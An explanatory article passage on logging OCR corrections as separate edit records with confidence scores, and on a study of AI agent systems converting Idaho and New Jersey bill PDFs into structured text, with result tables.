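Corrections often overwrite the OCR text, so nobody can later tell which words came from the scan. Guo and Wei (2026), in *From OCR to Analysis*, propose a separate record for every edit. Each record contains the document, page and position, the old and new text, the type of edit, and whether a rule, a model or a person made it. It can also include a confidence score, a review status and the part of the page, such as the body or a footnote.

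In one example, a model changes "Madifon" to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74, and nobody has reviewed the change. The original text stays intact, and the position of each edit refers to that text. Software can rebuild the document with all the edits, only those with high confidence scores, or only those a person approved.

Guo and Wei tested this on a small set of historical texts by using software to find names of people, places and organisations. The last column counts names that appeared, disappeared or changed compared with the raw text.

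| Corrections applied | Mentions found | Names that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,184 | – |
| All | 1,342 | 176 |
| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 1,287 | 121 |
| Approved by a person | 1,219 | 74 |

The 0.70 threshold kept about two-thirds of the extra mentions and avoided almost a third of the changes. This doesn't show that the text became more accurate, because changing a name may correct an error. The test measured how much the results depended on the corrections, not how many corrections were right.

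For rules, a team could accept most edits by default but require a person to approve any that change an operative word. Keeping a record of each edit would make mistakes easier to undo. If the team discovered that a correction model had been replacing unusual time limits with 30 days, it could find every such edit and restore the original text.

The records can't capture a change that happens during recognition. If a VLM reads "3 days" and writes "30 days", there is no earlier text, so there is no edit to log. Using a conventional OCR engine's output as the base text would at least expose the difference.

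### Converting bills into structured text

Where a legislature publishes only PDFs, a team can try to produce the structured version itself. Bansal and colleagues at Thomson Reuters tested this on 153 bills from Idaho and New Jersey. Their system has to reproduce the words, the hierarchy of sections, the deleted and added passages, and the citations to other laws.

The study compared three arrangements. In the simplest, a model by itself converted the PDF. In the second, one agent had 47 software tools, including one that looks up citations in an official list. In the full system, specialised agents shared the work and used the same tools. The overall score is the average of the accuracy of the text, the structure and the amendments, with a maximum of 1.

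| Model | Overall: model alone | Overall: one agent | Overall: full system | Amendments: full system | Citations resolved: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.677 | 0.872 | 0.948 | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.892 | 0.954 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.806 | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.943 |

The weakest model in the full system did better than the strongest models working alone. The share of documents scoring below 0.70 also fell from 31% to 4%. So a team may gain more from good tools and a careful division of work than from a larger model.

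Dropping "(10)" and a space from "ten (10) days" lowers the text score only from 1 to 0.9991 in a bill of the median length, about 5,800 characters. The amendment score is much stricter, because a deleted or added passage counts as correct only if every character matches. The amendment result is also more worrying, since even the full system scores about 0.9 and so gets roughly one amendment in ten wrong.

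Amendments can also have the right words in the wrong place. Bansal and colleagues checked the text before each matching passage and found that it agreed in 88.1% of cases. The other passages may be misplaced, or the mismatch may come from another error nearby.

The bills were official PDFs from only two states, so scanned statutes would probably be harder. Bansal and colleagues didn't report the cost per document. They treat expert review as a permanent part of the system and want reviewers to concentrate on citations and amendments, where the remaining errors matter most. To direct that review, the software must flag its doubtful answers, and they call reliable confidence estimates the main unsolved problem.
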